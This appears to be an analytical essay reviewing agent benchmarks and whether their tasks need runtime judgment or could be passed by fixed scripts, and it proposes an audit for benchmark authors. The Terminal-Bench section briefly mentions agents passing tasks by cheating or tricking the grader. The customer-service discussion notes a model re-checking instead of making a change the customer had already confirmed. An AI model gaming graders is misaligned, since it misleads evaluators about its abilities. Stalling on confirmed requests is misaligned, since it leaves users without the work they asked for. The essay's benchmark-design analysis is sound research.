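In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 recorded runs by 19 agents on the 500 Verified tasks. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.68). Claude 3 Opus typically started editing immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 read for about nine steps first and solved more than 78%. Agents that spent more of their steps running tests and other checks also tended to do better (correlation 0.50).

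The correlation may not show that coding depends on observation. It rests on 19 agents, and the better models among them also tend to read first. Claude Opus 4.5 would probably write better patches than Claude 3 Opus regardless of what either read. Changing the model inside SWE-agent moved the score by up to 51.5 points, while changing the harness around Claude 4 Sonnet moved it by only 3.8.

The agents didn't adjust how long they read to the size of the repair either. An agent that read for nine steps before a large repair also read for about nine steps before a one-line repair. A programmer could build that habit into a pipeline, as Xia and colleagues did when they made Agentless locate the fault before writing any code. Choosing what to read might still need judgment, but the timing of the first edit doesn't measure that.

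Mehtiyev and Assunção show how misleading such comparisons can be. When different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took 10% more steps on average. Yet every one of the 19 agents took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, because agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often.

Agents also read fairly few files. *RepoMirage* (2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the Verified tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened four on average. More than 80% of the tasks require changes to only one file, so a pipeline that picks three files at the start will often have everything it needs.

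Xia and colleagues provide stronger evidence by removing test results while keeping the model the same. Agentless solved 96 of the Lite tasks with all its tests, 81 with only the project's existing tests, and 77 when it ran no tests and submitted the most common patch. So about a fifth of its successes depended on running code. However, the model never saw the results. Ordinary code used them to reject bad patches, so these tasks required test results but didn't require a model to decide what to do about them.

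The tests helped even though they were often wrong. In 213 of the 300 tasks, the model produced a test that seemed to show the bug, but the developers' repair passed that test in only 94 of them. For 126 tasks, at least one of the 40 candidate patches was correct, so better selection alone could have raised the score from 32% to 42%.

Jiang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single pass on 100 Verified tasks, without using tests to select the patch, and it solved 51% of them. Given the sample size, a 2025 model that neither ran code nor chose what to read could solve between about 41% and 61% of the benchmark.

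Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a smaller model in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. GPT-5-nano solved 31 of 100 tasks in mini-SWE-agent. When they instead gave it all the files it needed in a 64,000-token prompt and asked for a single patch, it solved none. With the same setup, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%.

Supplying the right files removes the need to search, but many of the patches still failed for clerical reasons, such as wrong line numbers or references to files that didn't exist. Agentless avoids the line numbers by having the model quote the code it wants to replace. An agent can also see an error message and try again, which takes much less judgment than diagnosing a bug. The supplied files were also mixed in with a lot of irrelevant code, whereas successful agent runs usually stayed under 30,000 tokens. GPT-5-nano may have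 needed the loop mostly to keep its prompt short and its patches valid.

One of the 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study provides a natural version of the same test. ByteDance's Doubao model, running in the Trae harness, solved 78% of the tasks, though it checked its work in only 0.1% of its recorded steps. If the recordings are complete, a strong model can often solve tasks without test feedback. The recordings don't show whether it could also have succeeded without choosing which files to read.

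A cleaner experiment would give the same model, in one prompt, the files that an agent opened in a successful run, and ask for a patch in a format that it can't easily get wrong. If the model still succeeded, it would have needed those files but not the chance to react to test results. Checking whether a fixed search finds the same files would show whether an agent had to choose them.

### Why a failed task isn't evidence of judgment

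The tasks agents fail are not necessarily the ones that require judgment along the way. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that all 19 agents had failed even though the correct patch changes at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten of the 12 tasks it misjudged where in the program's design the repair belonged or how far the repair should go.

For example, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some high-density screens. Each time a user saved and reloaded such a figure, its resolution doubled again. The best agent tried to stop the doubling by editing four files that control the display. The developers instead added three lines that save the original value. The agent had already opened the right file, so more searching probably wouldn't have helped. It needed to better understand what it had read, and a model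 in a fixed pipeline would need to do the same.

Other failures have nothing to do with the agent. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited the records from building the third version of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work. The records cover 639 scored tasks, including some that reviewers rejected. No agent had passed 125 of these tasks without cheating. The audit sorted those 125 by the first problem it found in each.

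| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns cause at least half of the failures | 8 |
| The task can be passed only by tricking the grader | 4 |
| There is too little evidence that the task can be solved | 21 |
| The reference solution passes and no other fault appears ("certified-unsolved") | 78 |

Of the 125 failures, 47 (38%) aren't good evidence about what agents can do. In one task, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any real work. That task scored zero, the same as a task that agents attempted 33 times, typically writing about 275,000 tokens before they failed.

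The certified tasks are better evidence of difficulty, but Lue Chee Lip and colleagues note limits to the certification. For 53 of the 78 tasks, someone had run the reference solution only once. The grader might also reject other correct solutions, and agents may have failed while installing software, before reaching the part meant to be hard.

Even a sound certificate doesn't show that a task needs runtime judgment. The certificate requires the reference solution to pass, and that solution is a script. The agents failed to find that script, perhaps because the task called for replanning, but perhaps because they didn't know enough mathematics or couldn't write a long program without a mistake.

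Lue Chee Lip and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment that could narrow this down. Researchers would keep the model, tools and budget the same and add hints one at a time until the agent succeeded. If one missing fact were enough, the problem would probably be a lack of information. If the agent still failed with a full list of steps, the problem would be carrying them out.

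## How can a benchmark be built so that a fixed plan fails?

Any task with a working reference solution has at least one script that completes it. A benchmark designer can change the environment so that this script fails on the next run. Sticky actions do this in Atari games by sometimes repeating the player's last move. Agent benchmarks need changes that matter to the task, such as a file that already exists or a payment that doesn't go through.

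### Starting with the work half done

Most agent benchmarks start each task from a clean state, so an agent can plan as if nothing exists yet. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of office work on the command line in which some of the work already exists and may be partly finished, out of date or complete. A generator fills in a scenario template with details such as a city and a date, then produces the request, the starting state, a reference list of commands and the grader's checks together. The benchmark has 17 scenarios and 362 tasks.

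In one task, an agent has to finish preparing a release in New York. The next step is already on the task board and the meeting is on the calendar, but a handoff file and a recap email are missing. An agent that works through the usual checklist creates a duplicate task and meeting, and fails. In a Seattle task, the next step on the board is out of date and the meeting is missing, so the agent has to retire the old step, write a correct one and add the meeting.

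| Starting state | Correct response | Success across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Already complete | Leave it alone and send a recap | 90% to 100% for most models |
| Interrupted | Add only what is missing | 17% to 90% |
| One piece wrong | Replace that piece and keep the rest | 0% to 17% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 45.3%. Lai and colleagues attribute the wide range of scores on interrupted work to whether a model inspected the existing state before acting.

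A static program can also inspect the state. The rule "if the board has no next step, create one" works on both an empty board and the New York one. The New York request even includes instructions to finish the missing handoff file, send the recap and leave the existing setup alone, so someone could probably write the commands without looking at the calendar.

A fixed plan can pass because each task pairs one request with one starting state. A stronger design would combine one vague request, such as "get the New York release ready", with several starting states, and require the same script to pass in all of them. If four states needed four different sets of commands, a fixed sequence of commands would pass in at most one, but a script that checked the starting state first could still pass in all four.

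### Changing the website during the task

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, changed the website and kept the request the same. They built working copies of seven sites, including an email service, a shop and a patient portal, and ran each of 519 tasks twice, once with the site working normally and once with it altered. Some changes were in place before the agent started, such as decoy emails. Others happened during the task, when the server returned an error or the page did not respond to a click.

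*PrimBench*, which appears to document the same benchmark under an earlier name, includes a task to star an email. The server rejects the first two attempts with a temporary error and accepts the third, so an agent passes only if it keeps trying. The grader checks the server's records, not the page, so an agent that reports "Done" after the first attempt fails.

| | Normal site | Changed site | Drop |
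|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 points |
| People, first attempt (140 tasks) | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 points |
| People, second attempt (140 tasks) | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 points |

The six main agents lost 22.9 points on average. False confirmations caused many of the failures. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to the shop, the server returned a success message but recorded nothing, and the agent stopped there. Agents failed 70% of the runs with a false confirmation.

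Yin and colleagues also report that each agent failed between 40% and 68% of the tasks it had solved on the normal site. These percentages slightly overstate the effect, because an agent may fail a task on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. The drop in total score is the safer measure because it also counts tasks that an agent failed on the normal site but passed on the changed one. Gemini must have passed a few such tasks, since its failures on tasks it had previously solved amount to about 30 points but its score fell by only 27.6.

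Every change had to be identical whenever the same random seed was used, noticeable to the agent, recoverable with a limited number of extra actions, similar to a real kind of failure, and aimed mainly at one ability. Without the recovery requirement, a plan could fail simply because the task had become impossible.

### Foresight or replanning

A fixed action sequence would fail many of the changed tasks, but a careful programmer could write a program that handles a lot of them with a few general rules. The program could reread the record after every change, retry after a temporary error, and wait as long as the server specifies. *PrimBench* describes 29 families of changes, so a programmer who had read the list could write a branch for each family.

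If a plan written in advance could include a branch for a change, that change tests foresight rather than replanning. An agent may pass because it habitually checks its work, which a script could also do. Another agent may be good at finding new routes but fail because it believed a false confirmation and didn't look for a new route.

To test replanning, a designer needs changes that a script's author couldn't have written correct responses to in advance. One way is to publish some kinds of changes for practice and keep others secret for the test. General rules, such as rereading the record, may still handle some of the secret changes, so the designer also has to run a program that contains those rules and see which tasks it fails.

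### Decisions that emerge from the work

Another approach is to select tasks whose main decision nobody can state clearly at the start. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) contains 45 tasks, chosen and adapted from more than 2,000 public candidates. Twenty are for a single agent, and the other 25 belong to ten shared projects. Each request must contain enough information for the agent to make real progress, but the work must later raise a question that only the user can answer. For example, an agent booking a venue might find that the only room large enough is over budget, so the user has to choose between paying more and inviting fewer people.

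In the experiments, a second model called Jarvis watched the agent work and could pause it to ask a simulated user a question. Jarvis raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the single-agent tasks from 59.0 to 83.1 out of 100, asking an average of 0.7 questions per task. Other agents gained between 4.9 and 24.7 points on these tasks.

The gains suggest that the user's answers mattered, but they don't show that the agent had to ask its questions during the task. A program could have asked about the budget before it started. A useful control would let the agent ask the same number of questions at the beginning. If Claude's score stayed near 59, the important questions would depend on what the agent found during the work. Even then, a program could handle the venue problem if its author had foreseen it and written a branch for each answer.

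The scores also include partial credit, and every agent earned more than half of the points without asking anything. Strict pass-or-fail scoring would better show how often a plan that includes no questions to the user gets the whole task right.

### Experiments that determine the next step

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory where an agent controls a robot arm and reads instruments through cameras. In 30 of its 35 experiments, the agent has to measure or predict something, such as the concentration of an acid. In the other five, it has to build the best design it can, such as a bridge that carries as much weight as possible. The hidden quantities change in every version of a task, so an agent can't reuse an old answer.

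They also tested whether someone could plan the measurements in advance. Let $\xi_k$ be the conditions for measurement $k$ and $y_k$ the reading it produces. An experiment is "basic" if a standard list $(\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K)$, chosen before any readings, gives an accurate enough result. Eighteen of the 30 experiments are basic. The other 12 are "advanced", but only four of these are marked as needing a sequential design, in which

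$$\xi_k \text{ depends on } y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}$$

One of the four is an acid titration, in which the agent adds alkali and watches the pH. The pH changes very quickly near the neutral point, so the right dose each time depends on the last reading.

Gao and colleagues checked how well an agent could do without experimenting. The best single answer to each measurement task was accurate enough in only 4% of versions, and textbook designs succeeded in 6% of versions of the building tasks. For two of the building tasks, they also removed versions in which the best choice was to push a setting to its limit. Few benchmarks provide such direct evidence that a fixed answer fails.

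The designers' reference solution still completes all 30 measurement tasks using only the instrument readings, without access to the hidden quantities. If it calls no model, then a static program can do every task. For the titration, such a program could add large doses while the pH is far from neutral and small ones once it is close. The designers knew each experiment in detail, so a program written from the task description alone might do worse.

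Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 41.4% across all 35 tasks, but many failures came from operating the equipment. On five of the measurement tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 20% of the time when it controlled the arm itself and 90% of the time when software carried out each operation it chose.

The agents did slightly worse when they were also given a written procedure. GPT-6 Astra fell from 90% to 80%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 80% to 70%, and Kimi K3 from 70% to 40%. The agents sometimes followed the steps without adapting to the equipment, for example by reading a pointer before it had stopped moving. Each percentage seems to come from only ten runs, so the first two drops would each be a difference of one run.

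### Scripts and models on the same robot

Robotics researchers have compared scripts with model-based systems as conditions get harder. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) had a real robot arm pour water, coffee beans and other materials between containers. They ran each system ten times on each of four tasks.

| Task | Script | Model with fixed templates | Model without templates |
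|---|---|---|---|
| One source, little clutter | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Several sources | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Several materials | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Complex, cluttered scene | 10% | 60% | 40% |

The script won the simplest task by one trial and lost the hardest by five. Even the five-trial gap is not conclusive, since two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time.

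The second system is also less free than its name suggests. Its language model works out which containers the user means and can ask for clarification when a request is unclear, but the system is mostly a program with model calls, because a fixed template sets the order of picking up, moving, pouring and putting down. The model that chose its own sequence did worse on every task, so the results support using a model to interpret requests more than to replan.

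Retries mattered even more. When Hong and colleagues removed the retry mechanism from the template-based system, its average success rate fell from 72.5% to 25.0%. Ordinary code can retry a failed grasp, so recovering from a failure is not necessarily evidence of judgment.

In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built failures into the test. A simulated robot prepared dumplings, and the step that aligned the wrapper failed 30% of the time. A system that planned once and never adapted succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, while one that replanned after every step succeeded in all 100. In a harder test, where alignment failed half the time, a system with no retries succeeded in 49 of 100.

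These results follow almost directly from the failure rate the researchers chose. If a plan has one unreliable step that fails with probability $p$, and the system can attempt it $m$ times, its chance of success is

$$1 - p^m$$

A single attempt succeeds 70% of the time when the failure rate $p$ is 0.3 and 50% of the time when it is 0.5. In another test, Qin and colleagues raised the failure rate to 90%. At least one of three attempts should then succeed 27% of the time, and the systems limited to three attempts scored 27.7%.

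The planner that succeeded every time was also ordinary code. It checked which steps remained and listed them again, with no language model involved.

### A tie between a script and a model

A perturbation can also make a comparison unfair if it affects only one system. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) gave Llama-3 and a script the same simulated task of picking up a block and placing it in a target zone. In each of 75 trials, both systems had the same starting position and faults. The script succeeded in 48 trials and Llama-3 in 33.

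| Condition | Trials | Script | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed camera data | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreachable target position | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed data and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan text | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In the first five conditions, the script and the model succeeded and failed on the same trials. They differed only in the last, where the software damaged the text of the model's plan before the robot could use it. The script didn't write its plan as text, so this fault didn't affect it.

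Llama-3 wrote its whole plan before the robot moved and couldn't revise it when the block slipped, so the experiment compared two fixed plans. Two of the faults also couldn't reveal a difference between the systems. The delayed camera data misplaced the block by only 2.5 cm, which was within the gripper's tolerance, and neither system could recover from the unreachable positions. The tie therefore isn't evidence that models cope with physical faults as well as scripts in general, or that they have no advantage.

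Joy's matched trials are still a good design because they show which faults cause a difference. Without them, the model's lower total could have looked like poor reasoning.

### How often should things go wrong?

If a designer makes every run go wrong, a fixed plan will fail on almost every run, but only because of the designer's choice. How often runs go wrong should be based on real use, such as a company's records of how often its website returns an error.

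If a fraction $f$ of real tasks involves a disturbance, a system's expected success rate is

$$(1-f)\,s_{\text{normal}} + f\,s_{\text{disturbed}}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.1% on normal websites and 44.5% on changed ones. If 5% of real tasks involved such changes, its expected score would be 70.7%. If half did, it would be 58.3%.

How often hard jobs occur can also determine which system is better. Suppose a kitchen's pouring jobs were all like either the simplest or the hardest of Hong and colleagues' tasks. The script would do better overall if fewer than one in six jobs were like the hardest, and the template-based model would do better if more were. Ten trials per task are too few to set a firm threshold, but a benchmark made up only of hard scenes would not show that the script could do better when hard jobs are rare.

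Rare problems may still deserve many test cases, especially if a mistake would do serious harm. A designer can include extra cases and report the scores on normal and disturbed tasks separately, so that readers can weight the two scores by how often they expect problems to occur.

### An audit for benchmark authors

A benchmark author can investigate these questions by running progressively more capable systems on the same tasks. The audit below starts with the null agent, which the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends, and ends with the full agent.

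| System | What its author knows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Nothing about the task | The grader accepts inaction |
| Replay of a successful run after an identical reset | The answer | The environment repeats reliably |
| The same replay in varied environments | The answer to one version | One fixed sequence works across versions |
| Static program | The request, policy and documentation | The task needs no runtime judgment |
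| Program with model calls | The same | The task needs interpretation at most |
| Full agent | The same | The agent can complete the task |

The author should choose the variations before running any scripts. Otherwise it would be easy to keep adding changes until the scripts failed. Each variation also needs proof that recovery is possible, provided by a person or by a reference program that works across versions.

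Replaying a correct sequence on an identical reset mainly checks the benchmark. If the sequence fails there, something else has changed, such as a date or a login code. Replaying it in varied environments tests whether it works more generally.

The same model should write the programs and run the full agent, using the same interface for both. The model can practise on a few versions of each task while writing a program, but must freeze the program before the test. If the program then passes 29 unseen versions without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 90%. The agent should attempt each task at least five times across different versions.

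About 96 tasks solved by the agent are enough to estimate the scriptable share of its successes to within 10 percentage points, and 384 are enough for 5 points. If the agent solves 70% of the benchmark, the benchmark needs about 140 tasks for the 10-point margin or 550 for the 5-point margin. Tasks from the same template shouldn't count separately.

The author can then sort every task by the simplest system that completes it. This table uses invented results for a benchmark of 140 tasks:

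| Simplest system that completes the task | All tasks | Tasks the agent solves |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 8 | 6 |
| Fixed sequence | 30 | 26 |
| Static program | 45 | 38 |
| Program with model calls | 20 | 15 |
| None of these | 37 | 15 |
| Total | 140 | 100 |

In this example, 70 of the agent's 100 successes need no judgment during the task, including six that pass with an empty answer. Another 15 need a model to interpret content. At most 15 need replanning, and a better program might complete some of those. If an agent solves a task only sometimes, that task should count as the agent's average success rate on it instead of as 0 or 1.

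Readers can check these results only if the author publishes:

- the scripts, the date, who or what wrote them, and how much time or money that took
- what the scripts' author knew, including any practice versions
- the length limit and the success rate a script had to reach
- every kind of disturbance, how often it occurs in the test, and the evidence for how often it occurs in real use
- the result of every run, with normal and disturbed conditions separated

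### Costs and objections

Model fees for such an audit could be modest. At the prices Chow and colleagues paid per task, writing two programs for each of 140 tasks and running the agent five times in both normal and varied environments would cost about $700. Longer tasks would cost far more. In EmbodiedLab, Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of more than 30 million input tokens per run, most of them reused from a cache.

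The larger demand is probably on people's time. Someone has to create the variations and often the interface. Yin and colleagues needed people to make 560 attempts to check only 140 of their tasks, with two attempts at each task in each of two conditions. Even on their second attempt, people failed a quarter of the changed tasks. A designer has to find out whether such failures come from carelessness, an unclear request or a change that is too hard to notice.

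Varying the environment can make results harder to reproduce. Random seeds solve part of this problem, since the same seed produces the same changes in every laboratory. But once a seed is public, someone can write a script for the environment it produces. The designer can publish some seeds for practice, keep others private for scoring, and release the private ones when the benchmark is retired. Until then, outsiders have to trust the scores or ask the designer to run their systems.

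Seeds also don't fully control a simulated user. Chen and Chen give their simulated user a frozen profile, which keeps the facts the same, but a language model may still word an answer differently each time. Repeated runs can show how much this variation affects the results.

Some benchmarks don't need disturbances. For example, a test of routine returns only needs to report its scriptable share, so that nobody takes the score as evidence of replanning.

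Disturbances also become less useful as tests when agents grow familiar with them. Yin and colleagues suggest using their changes to train agents to check their actions and try other routes. That could make agents more reliable, but a trained agent might pass the same kinds of test by following a practised routine. To keep testing replanning, designers would have to introduce new kinds of disturbance and check each time that a general-purpose program can't handle them.

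## What does success on scriptable tasks show about capability?

Suppose an audit finds that scripts complete 85 of the 100 tasks an agent solved. A sceptic might say that the agent hardly made a decision, and a user might reply that it still did the work. Both can be right, because the sceptic is talking about the ability to make decisions during a task and the user is talking about the ability to complete it.

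### The deflationary argument

The sceptic's argument is deflationary, meaning that it reduces what a score can prove. It has four steps:

1. A static program completes the task, so completing it doesn't require judgment at runtime.
2. An agent that completes the task may therefore have used no such judgment. It may have settled on a routine at the start and followed it.
3. The pass alone doesn't show which of these happened.
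4. If scripts complete most of the tasks behind a score, most of that score can't support the claim that the agent adapts its decisions to what it finds.

Bayes' rule makes the third step precise. A pass changes the odds that an agent adapts, as opposed to following a plan it made at the start, by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{adapts})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{follows a plan})}$$

If an adaptive agent and a static program would each pass a task 95% of the time, even a hundred such passes don't change the odds that the agent being tested is adaptive. If the adaptive agent would pass 60% of the time and the static program 10%, a single pass multiplies those odds by six. If a static program could do 81% of WebArena's tasks, as its annotators judged, a high WebArena score is weak evidence that an agent adapts.

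A script's success can show that a task needs no judgment only if the script's author knew no more than the agent did at the start. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal. Its designers released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this as a reason not to treat public scores as progress. But the replay doesn't show that the games need no judgment, because the people whose moves it copies had to work out the rules first.

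The argument also doesn't show that an agent lacks judgment. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes an exam by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. Performance can overstate or understate ability, so a pass that proves little about an agent's judgment isn't evidence that the agent lacks it.

### Replies to the argument

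One reply is that every script needed an author, whereas the agent worked out what to do by itself for hundreds or thousands of different requests. This is a good reply, and it is stronger when a model also wrote the scripts, as in Baya, where people built the interface but a coding agent wrote each program. But it is about the ability to work out a procedure for a task rather than the ability to make decisions during it.

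How impressive success on scriptable tasks is depends on how much the procedures differ. ARC-AGI-3 proposes a practical test, in which two games are probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Nobody seems to have run this test on WebArena, but its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so an agent that solves them all has probably worked out a few hundred procedures rather than 812.

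Users often reply instead that they care only about the outcome. A shop that wants its returns processed has no reason to care whether the agent followed a routine. This is correct as long as the shop's work resembles the benchmark. But the benchmark result doesn't show whether the agent could still process returns if the returns page broke, and a shop whose returns are all routine could save money by running the script.

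The last reply is that planning well in advance is itself a capability. The patient-advocacy cases in BABA-Bench support this, because finding the route was most of the difficulty for the two models tested both with and without a route provided. An agent that can find such routes before it starts has a valuable skill, even if it never revises its plan afterwards.

### Which claims survive

These replies support some claims but not others. According to one account of test validity, which *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces to the psychologist Messick, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation. On this view, the same score can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another.

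| Claim about the agent | Does success on scriptable tasks support it? |
|---|---|
| It completes tasks like these under similar conditions | Yes |
| It can work out a procedure from a request | Yes, if nobody supplied the procedure and the model hadn't memorised the answer |
| It interprets unfamiliar content correctly | Only where a program needs model calls to pass |
| It changes its plan when something unexpected happens | No |
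| It would do as well in an environment that changes | No |

The last two claims may still be true, and other tests can support them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% on 55 games that the public can't see, using its provider's harness. In a slightly lower-scoring run, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Nobody could have written the moves in advance from the prompt, which gives no instructions beyond the goal of winning. A program could find the moves by brute force, but that usually takes far more actions. So current agents can work out what to do as they go, at least in games with fixed rules and a definite goal.

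### The converse error

A script's failure also doesn't show that a task needs judgment, because the script may have been unable to read the screen, lacked a fact, or had to work through a poor interface. An agent that passes where the script failed may only have better perception or more information. When an agent fails, the cause may likewise be something other than poor judgment. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows a missing ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having that ability. For example, a child may fail a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

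Lost memory explains GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games better than an inability to learn from experience does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness had been deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the history grew long. The model was therefore working out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3%.

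Agents sometimes fail because the task itself is faulty. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of them. In one, agents had to name an application whose details were unreadable. The instructions led them to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Every agent the researchers had tried failed the same 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions were later repaired, and all the leading agents now solve 15 of them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the corrected benchmark. It would therefore have been mostly wrong to assume that the tasks agents failed earlier were the ones that required judgment.

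In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers checked the hardest tasks from over 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. Four of the rejected tasks came from GAIA2 and depended on simulated events that never happened, so every attempt ran out of time. This would look like an agent failing to react if you saw only the score.

### Good single decisions and failed tasks

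If an agent fails at deciding, the cause could be its individual choices or how it combines them over a task. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both in October 2026. Many of the models it tested are "System-1" models, which pick from a supplied list of options in one pass without writing out their reasoning. In the single-decision test, a model sees a recorded moment from an agent's run and answers questions such as which action to take next. In the whole-task test, the model makes every choice itself in 127 environments, including online shops, coding and games.

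Chen and colleagues report that three models tied at 67.8% on single decisions. On whole tasks, the best model completed 32.9%, and small System-1 models completed at most 3.1%. The models that scored 32.9% and 3.1% are not among the three that tied, although all of them took both tests.

| Model | Single decisions correct | Single decisions unanswered | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 0.3% | 32.9% |
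| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.4% | 0.7% | 18.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Sol-2B | 46.4% | 24.7% | 3.1% |

The small models were also much worse at single decisions, scoring between 34% and 46%, so their failure on whole tasks is unsurprising. The difference among the tied models is more interesting, but they tied partly because Vega and Jev left about one question in seven unanswered, and these counted as wrong. On the questions they answered, they were right roughly 78% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen3.5-9B.

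A fairer comparison is between Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models answered nearly all the single decisions and were equally accurate, but Luna completed more than three times as many whole tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because one wrong choice changes everything that follows. That can explain why whole tasks are harder, but two equally accurate models would complete the same number of tasks if their errors accumulated at the same rate. The models must also differ in which steps they get wrong or in how well they recover. The single decisions also came from a different set of tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

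The whole-task scores don't show how much judgment the environments require. When environments were too easy, Chen and colleagues made them harder, then used a scripted policy to confirm that they were still solvable. Current AI could also do better than the best score, because the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, took only the part of the benchmark without agent tasks.

### Reading correctly and acting wrongly

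Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, examined the wrong choices more closely. They asked each model to choose the next action at 19,663 moments from simulated homes, customer service and other settings. Separately, they asked it factual questions about the same moments, such as whether the last action had worked. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came at moments when the model had answered every factual question correctly.

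That range is less dramatic than it sounds, because these models read the situation correctly most of the time. Most of their errors would fall at such moments even if reading correctly had no effect on what they did. Reading correctly does help a good deal, but it isn't enough. Jev, for instance, got all the facts right at 83% of the moments. It chose a wrong action at 21% of those, compared with 38% of the moments when it had misread something.

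The questions might also have missed a fact that mattered. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which four ordered rules determined the correct action and the questions covered every fact the rules used. Jev answered nearly all the questions correctly but chose the correct action only 79.1% of the time from the full history. Given only a list of the facts, it chose correctly every time. When ordinary code applied the rules to Jev's answers, 99.6% of the choices were correct. This program with model calls was more accurate than Jev making the whole decision from the full history.

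GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers, scored 92.8% when given the full history, and most of its errors came from misreading facts. Trouble combining facts therefore seems to be mainly a weakness of some fast models.

In a simulated home, telling Jev the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to the sink, raised its accuracy by 16.3 points, while giving it the relevant facts raised it by only 5.3. Jev could identify the right sub-goal by itself only 67% of the time. A sub-goal gives away part of the answer, but this is the closest the study comes to measuring replanning, and it is where Jev was weakest.

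Li and colleagues calculated the consequences of the actions that were marked wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read correctly. Between 34% and 96% of these actions, depending on the simulator, were as good as the expected action. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often replied to the customer or rechecked a record instead of making a change the customer had just confirmed. The answer key came from recorded successful runs, so this caution was marked as error.

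### Agents that don't follow their own plans

Many agents announce a plan before they begin, but that may not settle whether they planned ahead. Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested whether agents carry out these plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026). Three models each wrote a plan and then worked through the task in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in view. A rule-based checker counted a plan as followed only if the agent completed every step the checker could match, in the declared order. The agent could take extra actions between steps.

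The ranges in this table cover the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans followed | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

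Some decline with plan length is inevitable. If an agent has the same chance of following each step, doubling the number of steps squares its chance of following them all, so 40% would become 16%. The Mind2Web results roughly fit this pattern, but on ALFWorld the agents abandoned long plans much more often than a constant chance per step would produce.

The percentages are approximate. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the checker agreed with two human annotators only a little better than chance (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the annotators agreed with each other hardly more than they agreed with the checker. Leaving a plan can also be sensible, such as when a step turns out to be unnecessary. So a declared plan is poor evidence of how an agent worked, and departing from it doesn't prove good judgment.

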